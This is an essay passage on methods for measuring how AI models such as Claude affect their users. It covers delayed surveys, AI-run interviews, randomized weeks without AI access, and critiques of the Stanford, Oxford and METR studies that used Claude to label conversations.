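Delayed surveys are probably the cheapest way to get outcomes. Two weeks after a conversation, a company could ask a random sample of users whether the repair had held, or whether they had sent the message the assistant drafted and regretted sending it. People can answer these questions more reliably than they can say how much the assistant helped. But the surveys don't measure what would have happened without the assistant, and the hobby group in the UK advice trial shows how misleading that can be. A company would still need random assignment to learn what difference the assistant made.

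Interviews can explore what a fixed questionnaire would miss, and AI has made them cheap. Anthropic (2025) built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that plans questions with human researchers, interviews people in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, and helps analyse the answers. Its first test covered 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. In the accompanying survey, 86% of the general group and 97% of the creative group said that AI saved them time. Some of the interviews contradicted this. One mathematician said that checking the AI's output took about as much time as the AI saved, which a transcript of the conversation with the AI wouldn't show.

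The interviews have biases of their own, many of which Anthropic lists. It recruited participants through websites for paid online tasks, so they may have been unusually comfortable with technology. They knew they were talking to an AI about AI, which could have made them more polite about it. They also described their behaviour from memory. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly helped them do tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%. The participants may have overstated their own role, edited Claude's work after the chat, or differed from the people in the other sample. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need interviews and transcripts from the same people.

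In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 81% of them said AI had taken a step toward what they most wanted from it. One helpful occasion would be enough for someone to say this, and people who had given up on Claude were unlikely to accept the invitation, so the stories are more informative than the percentage. A South Korean user who was falling out with a friend talked to Claude about it instead of to the friend, and lost the friendship. An evaluator reading those conversations might well have found them supportive.

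These interviews aren't independent enough to correct Claude's scores, because Claude also asked the questions and classified the answers. If Claude tends to interpret vague replies as success, it could make the same mistake with both the conversation and the interview, and the two results would agree even though both were wrong. People could check for this by classifying a random sample of the interviews themselves, or the interviewer could end with a few factual questions whose answers need no interpretation.

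Periods without access to AI provide the comparison that surveys and interviews lack. Instead of using a single break, as in the two-week trial on loneliness, researchers can randomly choose which weeks each person goes without AI and compare that person's results with and without it. If a person's results in different weeks have a correlation of 0.8, this takes only a tenth as many people as comparing two separate groups, such as 90 instead of 900. The smaller sample is enough only if one week doesn't affect the next. Someone who puts off her spreadsheets until the assistant comes back will seem to have had an easy week without it and a slow one with it. People can also refuse to give up access, and those who agree keep any skills they learned with the assistant.

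Software sometimes records an outcome automatically. Anthropic compared Claude's labels for Claude Code sessions with the program's logs and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions Claude had labelled as writing or modifying code. This comparison checks the labels against recorded events instead of opinion, but it doesn't measure whether the code changes were good.

### What outsiders found in Claude's conversations

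Companies hold most of this data, and critics doubt that they will publish results that make them look bad. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said of company reports on AI use, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public collection of real AI conversations. Anthropic took a different approach in a 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR.

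The groups queried Anthropic's private data through Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude answers each question for every conversation. They received only totals and descriptions of clusters of similar conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say over the findings. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

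*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford group's findings from 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. Of the conversations that contained a task, 56% involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or had serious consequences. That is about 37% of all conversations, since 34% contained no task, although Anthropic's summary describes it as over half of Claude conversations. The user led the work in 72% of conversations. Claude did some teaching in 67% of conversations where the user was trying to learn or understand something, or about 47% of the total.

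Some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations, and in 78.7% of these the user actively tried to fix it. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, Claude judged that the friction had led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of cases. Nobody tested whether the users had learned anything or whether the finished work was better.

The Stanford group checked each of its questions on only ten WildChat conversations. The researchers labelled these conversations and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which matched only 56% of the time. They then reworded the instructions until all the labels matched. But they used the same conversations throughout, so the final 100% doesn't show how well the questions would work on others. Even ten matches out of ten on new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy as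 low as 69%. The researchers also ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, which confirmed that the labels varied between conversations but not that they were correct.

WildChat is also a poor substitute for Claude's own conversations because its users are more casual and do more creative writing. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data. The problem was hard to notice because nobody could read the conversations behind the totals.

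Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and seemed satisfied when it simply helped. The pattern of feelings such as frustration, absorption and enjoyment resembled the pattern in a separate study of web browsing.

We should be more cautious about these results than about Stanford's. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's published accuracy figures cover conversation topics but not its judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Oxford's results depend on both kinds of judgement. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, so if a friendly exchange leads it to describe both as warm, the link between Claude's warmth and people's mood could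 come partly from the evaluator. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading answers.

METR studied Claude Code conversations from before and after the release of a new model. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save people considerably more time than older ones. Of the three groups, METR came closest to checking its evaluator against measured outcomes. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with the times developers had recorded in an earlier study. Anthropic reports that the two correlated but doesn't say how strongly. A correlation is better evidence for comparisons between models than for any particular figure for time saved, and even the comparison could be misleading if people gave the newer model different kinds of tasks.

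All three groups had scores for a quarter of a million conversations but no outcomes for the same users. Anthropic drew a separate random sample for each study, so the groups couldn't follow anyone over time. In a future pilot, researchers could survey a random sample of consenting users a month later, and Anthropic could match the answers to Claude's scores on its own servers without giving the researchers any transcripts. The correction needs only the average score, the average difference between outcome and score, the spread of each, and the two sample sizes. Those six numbers would reveal almost nothing about any individual. If the researchers also randomly assigned some people to wait a month for access, they could correct an estimate of how much better off Claude made its users.
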